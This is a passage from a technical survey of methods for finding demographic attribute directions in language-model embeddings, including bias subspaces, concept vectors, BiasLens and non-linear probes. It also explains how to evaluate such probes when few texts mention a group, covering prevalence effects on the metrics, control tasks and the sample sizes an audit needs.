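The first component explained most of the variation among the differences, much more than it does for ten random vectors. The choice of pairs still matters. The researchers tested each pair as a crude classifier, labelling a word female if it was closer to the pair's female member. On words that crowd workers considered gendered by definition, she–he was right 92% of the time and Mary–John 75%.

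In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the method to attributes with more than two groups. They used sets containing one word for each group. A set for religion might be "Christian", "Jewish" and "Muslim". They subtracted each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, then computed the first few principal components of the results from all the sets. These components span a bias subspace.

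The components are hard to interpret when there are more than two groups. A gender direction has a female end and a male end, but a component for three religions is a direction in which the words vary a lot, and it might contrast Muslims with Christians and Jews together. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure the size of a word's bias component but can't identify the extreme of each group. They also note that their word lists come from research on the United States and may not suit other cultures.

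Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, replaced principal components with averages. For two groups, the direction is the average vector of one group's terms minus the average of the other's. For more groups, they chose a default group and subtracted its average from each other group's average. They then made these directions perpendicular by removing from each one its overlap with those before it.

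This makes the order of the groups matter. If "Christian" is the default, the "Muslim" and "Jewish" directions may share a part that means "not Christian", and whichever direction comes first gets all of that part. The paper warns users about the default group and the overlap.

In their 2025 study, Schröder and colleagues used a simpler version. If $\hat{e}_i$ is the average embedding of the terms for group $i$ and there are $n$ groups, the direction for group $i$ is

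$$a_i = \hat{e}_i - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat{e}_j$$

and a text with embedding $h$ gets the score $s_i = a_i \cdot h$. There is no default group, and the order doesn't matter. Anything that all the groups' terms have in common also cancels. If every religious term adds the same "religion" vector to its embedding, that vector is in $\mu$ too and disappears from $a_i$, so a comment about theology in general shouldn't score highly for any religion. A CAV trained against mostly non-religious comments lacks this protection.

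The directions don't depend on how common a group is in any dataset, but they require well-chosen terms, and Schröder and colleagues chose theirs for ethnicity from a US perspective. Averages of isolated terms also may not be reliable for scoring whole comments, where the same words appear among many others and the group may be only implied.

### Why the scores sum to zero

Subtracting the mean has a consequence that is easy to miss. Adding up the directions of all the groups gives

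$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{e}_i - n\mu = 0$$

because $n\mu$ is the sum of the $\hat{e}_i$. A text's scores across the groups therefore sum to zero as well:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = h \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 0$$

This holds for every text, whatever its topic. A comment that scores above zero for one religion must score below zero for at least one other.

With two groups, the directions are exact opposites, since $a_{\text{female}} = (\hat{e}_{\text{female}} - \hat{e}_{\text{male}})/2 = -a_{\text{male}}$. For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first rises when a text mentions a woman, the second rises when it mentions a man, and the third is unrelated to gender. If the female terms average (4, 0, 2) and the male terms average (0, 4, 2), then $\mu$ = (2, 2, 2), the female direction is (2, −2, 0) and the male direction is (−2, 2, 0).

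| The text mentions | Embedding | Female score | Male score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | (3, 0, 1) | 6 | −6 |
| a man | (0, 3, 1) | −6 | 6 |
| a woman and a man equally | (3, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| a woman, and a man in passing | (3, 2, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| nobody | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A text about a couple gets the same scores as a text about the weather, and a text that mentions the man only in passing gets a negative male score. The embedding contains both mentions, so a one-versus-rest classifier could use (1, 0, 0) for "female" and (0, 1, 0) for "male", and would get all five texts right with a cut-off of 1.5. Schröder and colleagues saw this problem in their data: texts that mention both genders were difficult for the bias subspaces.

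The problem shrinks as the number of groups grows. Suppose each group has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and a text mentions $k$ of the $n$ groups equally strongly. Each mentioned group then gets a score proportional to $1 - k/n$, and each of the others gets one proportional to $-k/n$. With five religions, a text that mentions two of them scores 0.6 on each, while a text that mentions only one scores 0.8 on it. With two genders, a text that mentions both scores 0 on each, while a text that mentions only one scores 0.5 on it.

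So adding a list of nonbinary terms would change the scores for men and women too. In the example, if those terms had their own direction of equal strength, the text about a couple would score 4 for female, 4 for male and −8 for nonbinary. Schröder and colleagues considered adding nonbinary gender but kept to two genders so they could compare the methods on the same groups.

We could also subtract the average of neutral terms instead of $\mu$. If that average were (0, 0, 2), the female direction would be (4, 0, 0), the male direction would be (0, 4, 0), and the text about a couple would score 12 on both. But features that all the groups share would no longer cancel.

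A score of zero also isn't a reliable cut-off for deciding whether a text mentions a group, because the scores depend on which other groups are in the list. Schröder and colleagues found it hard to set a threshold for bias subspaces, so they reported only correlations for them.

### Variants that need fewer labels

A language model can do some of the labelling itself. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey and colleagues gave a model a sentence, asked which gender it indicated, and supplied the start of an answer, such as "The gender mentioned is". They then added up the probabilities of 11 female next words, including "she" and "woman", and did the same for 11 male ones. The difference is the sentence's disparity score:

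$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

Sentences above 0.05 went into a female set, those below −0.05 into a male set, and the rest into a neutral set. The researchers sampled 800 prompts for each gender. They subtracted the average neutral representation $\bar{h}_o$ from each prompt's representation and took an average weighted by the disparity scores:

$$v_{\text{female}} = \frac{\sum_x s_x\,(h_x - \bar{h}_o)}{\sum_x s_x}$$

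The sums run over the female set, and a prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. They computed $v_{\text{male}}$ in the same way, scaled both vectors to unit length, and subtracted the male vector from the female one. Without the scaling, $\bar{h}_o$ would cancel in the subtraction and the result would be a weighted difference of means.

Projections onto this vector matched the disparity scores better than projections onto the ordinary difference of means in six of eight models, and about equally well in the other two. This match measures agreement with the model's own answers. If the model answers "female" whenever a sentence describes a nurse, the vector will partly represent nursing, and the agreement will still be high. That is a problem for someone who needs to find texts about women, though not for someone who wants to know what the model treats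 as female.

The method can also misclassify texts that mention both genders. If a sentence about a couple makes the model split its probability evenly between the genders, the sentence has a disparity score of about zero and is placed in the neutral set with sentences that mention no people.

The zero point may also shift on new data, even when the direction still works. When Cyberey and colleagues applied a vector to another set of sentences, the projections still correlated with the model's bias (0.82), but most fell on the female side of zero. Debiasing with the vector worked better after they subtracted the average representation of a sample of the new sentences. The published version of the paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), extends the approach to racial bias.

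*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses model-written examples instead. Its method, BiasLens, measures whether a concept such as "doctor" is closer to "male" or to "female" inside a model. GPT-4o writes 150 sentences for each of the three concepts, and a logistic regression at every layer separates each concept's sentences from random web text. The weights of these classifiers are ordinary CAVs.

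BiasLens then uses the CAVs to push a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", towards the concept. At each layer it adds the CAV repeatedly until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many, converts the final layer's representation before and after this push. After scaling both results to a standard size, BiasLens subtracts one from the other to get a vector $C$ for the concept. The bias score is

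$$\big|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\big|$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a demonstration, Gao and colleagues pushed a prompt about a theatre towards "food". The share of active features related to food rose from 0% to 14.7%, and the model began to describe drinks and a menu.

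The training data is a likely weak point. All the positive examples come from GPT-4o and all the negative ones from the web, so a classifier could separate them partly by writing style, and every concept's CAV would then share a "written by GPT-4o" component. Taking the difference of two cosines should remove some of this component's effect on the bias score, but labelling texts with the CAVs alone would include no such correction. The bias score also uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether "doctor" leans male or female.

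### What a non-linear probe could find

All the methods above score a text with a weighted sum of its numbers. A non-linear probe puts at least one hidden layer in between:

$$s = v \cdot \max(0,\, Wh + b) + c$$

The maximum applies to each entry separately, so a hidden unit can respond to some texts and stay at zero for others.

A hidden layer helps when the meaning of one number in an embedding depends on another. Suppose the first number is 1 for formal texts and −1 for casual ones. The second is 1 for formal texts by women and casual texts by men, and −1 for the other two kinds. Women's texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four kinds are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. Two hidden units can separate them. One outputs the sum of the two numbers when that sum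 is positive, the other outputs the sum's absolute value when it is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Their outputs add up to 2 for every text by a woman and 0 for every text by a man.

Non-linear probes can do better than linear ones even when the encoding is linear. Suppose a model places young people at −1, middle-aged people at 0 and old people at 1 along a single direction. A one-versus-rest linear classifier can pick out the young or the old, but not the middle-aged, because it has only one cut-off and they lie between two. A better score from a non-linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the attribute lacks a direction.

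In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) argue for non-linear probes as a safety check. Methods that delete gender from embeddings, such as LEACE, usually aim to defeat linear classifiers, and non-linear ones may still recover it. That seems a good reason to use a non-linear probe after deletion, but a weaker reason to use one on the original embeddings, where a linear probe may find gender easily.

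A linear probe on an embedding of 3,072 numbers has 3,073 parameters to estimate, while a probe with 100 hidden units has about 307,000. The larger probe can therefore more easily learn quirks of the labels when there are few labelled texts. It also provides no single concept direction, because the combination of numbers that raises the score can differ from text to text.

### Choosing the layer and the pooling

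Every method also needs a layer to read from. Schröder and colleagues (2026) used the last one, which is convenient because classifiers built on language models usually read from it too. But the last layer isn't always the most informative. In *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* (2026), probes that distinguished abstract from concrete words improved quickly over the early layers, did best in the middle and got worse towards the end. For gender, Cyberey and colleagues found that agreement with the model's answers tended to rise with depth. They excluded the 5% of layers nearest the output and chose the layer whose projections least often had the wrong sign, giving more weight to sentences with strong disparity scores.

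Researchers who try many layers should choose one using texts that they leave out of the final test, or the best result will be partly luck. A direction estimated at one layer may not mean the same thing at another.

If a model lacks BERT's special classification token, researchers who want a single token to represent the text must choose another. Jourdan and colleagues list the end-of-text token for models with a separate encoder and decoder, and the first predicted token for models that only generate text. Schröder and colleagues (2025) added a classification token to the end of the input. Such a model was not trained to use that token as a summary, so the token's vector may represent the text poorly.

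With mean pooling, the score of a text is the average of the scores of its $T$ tokens:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t$$

If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, a 20-token comment averages 0.5 and a 200-token comment averages 0.05. Attention spreads information between tokens, so the dilution is usually less extreme. Still, a single mention of a group in a long comment may be hard to detect, and a cut-off chosen on short texts may fail on long ones. This problem especially affects bias subspaces, because their directions come from terms only a few tokens long.

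The table sets out what each method needs and the problem most likely to affect it.

| Method | Texts with group labels | Other inputs | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | None | Includes every other average difference between the sets |
| CAV | Yes | Suitable negative examples | Can fit meaningless labels when texts are few |
| CBM | Yes | A task label for each text | Concepts can drift towards the task |
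| Bias subspace from principal components | No | Matched sets of words | With three or more groups, no component belongs to one group |
| SAME with mean subtraction | No | A list of terms for each group | Scores sum to zero, so mentions of several groups can cancel |
| Probability-weighted vectors | No | Prompts, word lists and the model's output probabilities | Includes the model's own stereotypes |
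| BiasLens | No | 150 generated sentences for each concept, web text and a sparse autoencoder | CAVs may pick up the style of generated text |
| Non-linear probe | Yes, preferably many | None | Gives no single direction and can learn quirks of the labels |

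## Scoring a probe when few texts mention the group

A direction found by any method gives every text a score. Researchers judge the direction by comparing these scores with the labels on texts not used to fit it. They use several measures of agreement, and when few texts mention the group, the same direction can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### The measures and what guessing earns

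Some measures need yes-or-no answers. The researcher chooses a cut-off, and the probe flags every text that scores above it. A flagged text is a true positive (TP) if it mentions the group and a false positive (FP) if it doesn't. An unflagged text is a false negative (FN) if it mentions the group and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list the standard formulas:

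$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Accuracy is the share of the probe's answers that are right. Precision is the share of flagged texts that mention the group, and recall is the share of texts mentioning the group that the probe flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

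The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. One set is the labels, coded 1 and 0, and the other can be either the raw scores or the flags, also coded 1 and 0. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* shows that with flags, the result equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure common in biology and medicine.

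AUROC and PR-AUC need no cut-off because they use the ranking of the texts. AUROC is the chance that a random text that mentions the group scores above a random text that doesn't. Researchers usually estimate PR-AUC by going down the list from the highest score, calculating the precision so far at each text that mentions the group, and averaging the results.

A score only means something next to what guessing would earn. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of texts that mention the group.

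| Measure | What guessing earns | At 50% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of the larger class, by always giving the commoner answer | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Precision | $\pi$ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Recall | The share of texts flagged | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |
| F1 | $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, by flagging every text | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
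| PR-AUC | $\pi$ | 0.50 | 0.02 |

People most often overlook the row for F1. An F1 of 0.45 is more than ten times the score from guessing when prevalence is 2%, but at 50% it is lower than the score from flagging every text. The directions that Schröder and colleagues trained on other data and tested on BIOS scored 0.45. If women and men are about equally common in BIOS, flagging every text would have scored higher. The directions may still be useful, because a badly placed cut-off can make F1 low even when the ranking is good.

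### One probe at three prevalences

Suppose a probe flags 90% of the texts that mention a group and 5% of the texts that don't. The table shows its results on 10,000 texts. AUROC and PR-AUC here use only the flags, and ties count as half a win for AUROC.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention the group | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 900 | 180 |
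| Wrongly flagged | 250 | 450 | 490 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of flags with labels | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PR-AUC | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The probe distinguishes the two kinds of text equally well in every column. At 2% prevalence, texts without a mention outnumber those with one 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more wrong flags than right ones. The probe's accuracy there is 94.9%, the highest of the three columns, but a probe that never flags anything would be 98% accurate.

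The correlation is sometimes presented as a remedy. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, describes the Matthews coefficient as a robust measure for unbalanced data. It does have a fixed chance level, and it doesn't matter which class counts as positive. But it still depends on prevalence. If $q$ is the share of texts that the probe flags, a formula equivalent to one in *Mind your prevalence!* is

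$$r = (\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}) \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

In the example, the first factor is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 at any prevalence. The square root is almost exactly 1 at 50% prevalence but only 0.56 at 2%, where the probe flags 6.7% of the texts.

Correlations with raw scores also shrink when fewer texts mention the group. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread and averages three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.98 at any prevalence, but the correlation falls from 0.83 when half the texts mention the group to 0.39 when 2% do. A bias subspace with a correlation of 0.39 for a rare religion may therefore separate the texts as well as one with a correlation of 0.83 for gender.

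F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. At 2% prevalence, F1 is 0.41 when the positive class is texts that mention the group, and 0.97 when the positive class is texts that don't. The plain average of the two, called macro F1, is 0.69, and the average weighted by class size is 0.96. A results table may call any of these four numbers "F1", even though they all come from the same answers.

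### Choosing between AUROC and PR-AUC

AUROC ignores prevalence, so it can make a probe look better than it is in use. For this reason, Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves for unbalanced data. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, describes a simulated classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32. Someone who has to read the flagged texts would want to know the average precision.

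McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that PR-AUC is simply the better measure for rare classes. They show that the two differ in which mistakes they count most. For each text that mentions the group, take its score $t$ as a cut-off and let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of the other texts that score higher. Then

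$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{average of } \text{FPR}(t), \qquad \text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\cdot \text{average of } \frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

PR-AUC divides the false positive rate at each cut-off by the share of all texts that score above that cut-off. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower the score more than mistakes further down.

For example, suppose that two of ten texts mention the group, and they rank second and ninth. Moving the second-ranked text up to first raises PR-AUC by 0.25, while moving the ninth-ranked text up to eighth raises it by only 0.014. Either move raises AUROC by 0.0625.

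Selecting a method by pooled PR-AUC can disadvantage rare groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated a classifier for two populations, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. When they repeatedly picked the change that most improved overall PR-AUC, the gains went mainly to the population with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the other population's AUROC fell. Picking by AUROC improved both. On four real tabular datasets, they found the same tendency where the populations' positive rates differed a lot, and mixed results elsewhere. A researcher who pools the answers for all religions into one PR-AUC and selects a method by it could likewise favour improvements for Christians over those for Hindus.

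AUROC is the better choice for comparing groups or datasets, and precision for deciding whether a probe's flags are usable. Accuracy, precision, F1, PR-AUC and correlation can't be compared between groups or datasets with different prevalences unless the researcher adjusts them. The adjustment is simple for precision, because recall and the false positive rate determine it at any prevalence:

$$\text{precision at } \pi = \frac{\text{recall} \cdot \pi}{\text{recall} \cdot \pi + \text{false positive rate} \cdot (1-\pi)}$$

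Even AUROC isn't fully comparable across datasets, because it depends on what the other texts are like. Comments about Islam are easier to distinguish from comments about football than from comments about Judaism, and datasets contain different proportions of each.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can also beat the guessing scores in the table for reasons unrelated to the attribute. The shuffled-label check described for CAVs can reveal some of these. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran it ten times for each probe in a study of small models trained on synthetic sequences. On a task where guessing is right half the time, the average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes trained on the true labels reached at least 0.9997. If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance by more than random variation can explain, something is wrong with the split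 or the scoring.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test of whether a probe memorises things that recur, such as words. Shuffling the labels of individual texts doesn't reveal this, because the shuffled labels vary between appearances of the same word. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which tag belongs to each word.

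Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech, because the probe could have learned nearly all the answers word by word. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its real-task accuracy only to 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

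Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

To adapt the control task to sensitive attributes, a researcher has to assign random labels to whatever recurs across the texts. In a collection of chatbot conversations, that may be the participants, so each participant would get a random gender and keep it for all of their conversations. If the control probe beats chance on the test conversations, it is identifying individual participants, and the researcher should split the data by participant, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. With template sentences, the researcher would assign the random labels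 to the names or group words.

The control labels should be as rare as the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict success on a task from a hidden state. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept every position's success rate intact. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another. For biographies, shuffling gender labels within each occupation would keep each occupation's share of women intact, so a real probe could beat the control only by telling women from men in the same occupation.

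*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word one fixed random tag, whereas in natural language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Such a task is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. In its experiments, control accuracy fell substantially when the trained language model was replaced with one that had random weights, so the representations matter too. A selectivity of 20 points may therefore not mean the same thing in two different models. Comparing probes on the same representations is safer.

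### Balanced test sets

Sampling equal numbers from every group also gives a clear chance level. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the vectors that a language model computes while summarising hospital notes reveal the patient's recorded race. Of the 239,467 notes, 71.7% belong to white patients and 3.3% to Asian patients, so a probe that always predicts "white" would be right about 72% of the time. Liu and colleagues drew 4,000 training notes and 500 test notes for each of five categories (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other), so any guessing strategy is right 20% of the time on average.

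With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any attempt to hide race, probes on the last token's vector were right 22% to 24% of the time, and probes on the average of all token vectors were right 27% to 35% of the time. The second result is clearly better than guessing in the balanced test, though both would look like failures against a baseline of 72%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to hide race in the last token's vector. Probe accuracy on that vector fell to 20.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.8% to 21.9%. They computed the interval by repeatedly resampling patients instead of notes, since several notes from one patient aren't independent evidence. The interval includes 20%, so the result is consistent with guessing, but the vector could still contain enough information about race to raise accuracy by almost two percentage points. A linear probe on the averaged vector still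 identified race correctly about 32% of the time.

A similar test used equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time. Probes identified gender from the averaged vector with at least 99.5% accuracy, both before and after fine-tuning to hide gender at the last token.

Balancing leaves only 25,000 notes, about a tenth of the total, because the smallest group limits the size of the balanced sets. A balanced test also gives a poor estimate of precision in practice. The probe in the earlier example has a precision of 0.95 in a balanced test but 0.27 at the group's true prevalence of 2%.

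### When most texts contain no clue

In the examples so far, prevalence is the share of texts with a positive label. But a text can have a label without containing anything that reveals it. Hai and Li (2026) measured how much such texts obscure a probe's performance in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They used four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four attributes with two groups each: men and women, white and Black people, Christians and Muslims, and young and elderly people.

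The sentences came from 340 contexts, such as a frame about working in a given profession. For each attribute, every context appeared with both markers of a contrasting pair, such as "man" and "woman", which made 680 marked sentences. Another 680 unmarked sentences used "person" or "individual" in the same contexts. The probe had to predict which of the two group labels each sentence had. The unmarked sentences got random labels, so no probe could do better than chance on them.

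The probe was a logistic regression on the average token vector from the middle layer. Hai and Li trained it on four fifths of the data and scored it on the rest, rotating the held-out fifth until every sentence had a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. They kept all sentences from the same context in the same fifth and repeated the procedure with five random splits.

When every sentence had a marker, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had one, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Both tests used the same models and markers.

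Hai and Li derived a formula for the highest AUROC that any probe can reach. It assumes that the representations form bell-shaped clusters of equal spread, with the unmarked texts halfway between the two marked groups. Let $\alpha$ be the marked share and $s$ the distance between the marked groups in standard deviations. Draw one text with each label. There are three possibilities:

- Both are marked, with probability $\alpha^2$. The probe ranks them correctly with probability $p_2 = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
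- Exactly one is marked, with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The distance is now only half as large, so the probability of a correct ranking is $p_1 = \Phi(s/2\sqrt{2})$.
- Neither is marked, with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$. The ranking is right half the time.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}(\alpha) = p_2\,\alpha^2 + 2p_1\,\alpha(1-\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2$$

If the marked groups are far apart, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both practically 1, and the formula reduces to

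$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}(\alpha) \approx 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}$$

With a marked share of 30%, the three terms are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which add up to 0.755. Even a probe that never misreads a marker can't exceed this ceiling, because 49% of the pairs contain no marker. The measured AUROCs were 0.03 to 0.08 below the ceiling, which Hai and Li attribute to the small number of training sentences.

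They also tested the whole curve by estimating $s$ for each combination from the marked sentences alone and using it to predict the AUROC at nine marked shares. They averaged the prediction error for each of the 24 combinations. The median of these averages was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. This is good evidence that the marked share explains most of the drop, at least for template sentences with explicit markers.

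A perfect AUROC is a poor way to compare models, because the formula gives at least 0.997 for a fully marked test once the distance $s$ reaches 4. The estimated distances ranged from 8.3 for gender in Qwen to 39.8 for age in the largest GPT-2, yet both had an AUROC of 1.000. The distances also depend on the templates. When Hai and Li had a language model rewrite some of the sentences to sound more natural, the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, but the distances fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen, $s$ dropped from 8.3 to 2.8.

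A non-linear probe doesn't raise the ceiling, because a linear score is already the best possible under the formula's assumptions. In 72 tests on the real models, a probe with a hidden layer had a median AUROC 0.015 lower than the linear probe, and a kernel method, which can draw curved boundaries, was 0.068 lower. Hai and Li also proved that linear probes lose accuracy if representations lie on a curved surface, since straight lines cut across the curve. They confirmed this on artificial spheres but could estimate the curvature in language models only roughly.

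### The sample size below which a null result means nothing

Before concluding from an AUROC of 0.51 that the model doesn't encode the attribute, an auditor needs to know how much the AUROC would vary by chance and how high it could have been.

If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC on held-out texts averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

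where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of texts with each label. The approximation holds if there are $n/2$ of each. A test with a 5% false alarm rate counts an AUROC as a detection if it exceeds 0.5 by at least $1.645\,\sigma_0$. To detect a real signal 80% of the time, the true AUROC has to exceed 0.5 by about $(1.645 + 0.84)\,\sigma_0$. The 80% is the test's power.

Take a marked share of 2% and markers that the model separates perfectly. The ceiling is 0.5 + 0.02 × 1.98 / 2 = 0.5198, so the most that an auditor can hope to detect is an excess of 0.0198. Solving for $n$ gives

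$$n \geq \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2}{3 \times 0.0198^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

Only about 105 of these texts contain a marker. If the auditor has 1,000 texts instead, $\sigma_0$ is 0.018 and an AUROC has to reach 0.530 to count as a detection, which is above the ceiling of 0.520. Even a perfect direction would reach that threshold only by chance, about 29% of the time. A null result from this audit is almost uninformative, and Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as underpowered rather than describing the model as unbiased.

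The same calculation gives the sizes below. The last column applies to the cross-validated scores that Hai and Li used, which need about twice as many texts.

| Marked share | Highest possible AUROC | Held-out texts needed | Marked texts among them | Texts needed with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 10 | 62 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 | 23 | 450 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 | 43 | 1,700 |
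| 2% | 0.520 | 5,300 | 105 | 10,300 |
| 1% | 0.510 | 21,000 | 208 | 41,000 |

Halving a small share of marked texts roughly quadruples the number of texts needed. These numbers are minimums because the theory assumes the auditor already has the best direction. On artificial data, where Hai and Li knew the true distances, a probe that had to learn its direction needed a share of marked texts 2 to 2.5 times the theory's boundary at the same sample size.

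Weaker signals take many more texts to detect. If the marked groups are only one standard deviation apart, as might happen when a text hints at an attribute without naming it, an auditor needs about 68,000 texts when 2% of them are marked. The auditor should therefore decide in advance what size of signal matters. A null result from a large enough sample is then evidence against a signal of that size, though smaller ones remain possible.

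### Calibrating the test

The formula for $\sigma_0$ assumes that the auditor fits the direction on one set of texts and scores it once on another. Cross-validation breaks this assumption because each text helps train the probes that score other texts. Hai and Li measured the effect by running their full procedure on random numbers, which contain no signal. They did this 1,000 times in most settings.

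The AUROC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as $\sigma_0$ predicts. A test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 7% to 11% of the time. Treating the five random splits as independent experiments raised the false alarm rate to between 22% and 32%, because all five reuse the same sentences. Hai and Li therefore multiplied $\sigma_0$ by 1.4, which brought the rate down to between 2% and 4%. Because of this factor, cross-validation also needs about twice as many texts, since 1.4² = 1.96.

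This correction removed 14 detections from the 216 points on their curves. All 14 were at marked shares of 2%, 5% or 10%, where detection is marginal according to the theory. A study of rare groups has many marginal results like these.

Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. On the random data, a set of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false alarm 83% to 95% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 24 and applying the factor of 1.4 cut this to 3% or less. An auditor who tests ten religions in six models and reports the one result that stands out needs a correction like this.

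### The best layer

Hai and Li also probed every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and of BERT-base. When every sentence had a marker, the AUROC was close to 1 at all depths, so the test couldn't show any difference between layers. When 30% of sentences had one, the best layer always beat the last layer, by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. The gap was larger in BERT. The best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute.

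Hai and Li attribute the result to their markers being individual words, which early layers represent most directly. The result may therefore not hold for attributes that a text only implies. The smaller gains could also be due to chance, as in any search over layers. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the last layer, which Schröder and colleagues (2026) used, is a good default. Trying the other layers takes little extra computation.

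### Why it matters how unmarked texts count

The ceiling of 0.755 depends on the random labels that Hai and Li gave to unmarked texts. In datasets such as Jigsaw, a comment that mentions no religion is instead a negative example for "Muslim", so the absence of a marker correctly indicates the label. A probe that never misreads a marker could then reach an AUROC of nearly 1 at any prevalence. In Hai and Li's model, the probe would have to separate one marked group from unmarked texts $s/2$ away. At their smallest $s$, 8.3, the AUROC would be 0.998 whether 30% of the comments mention Muslims or 2%.

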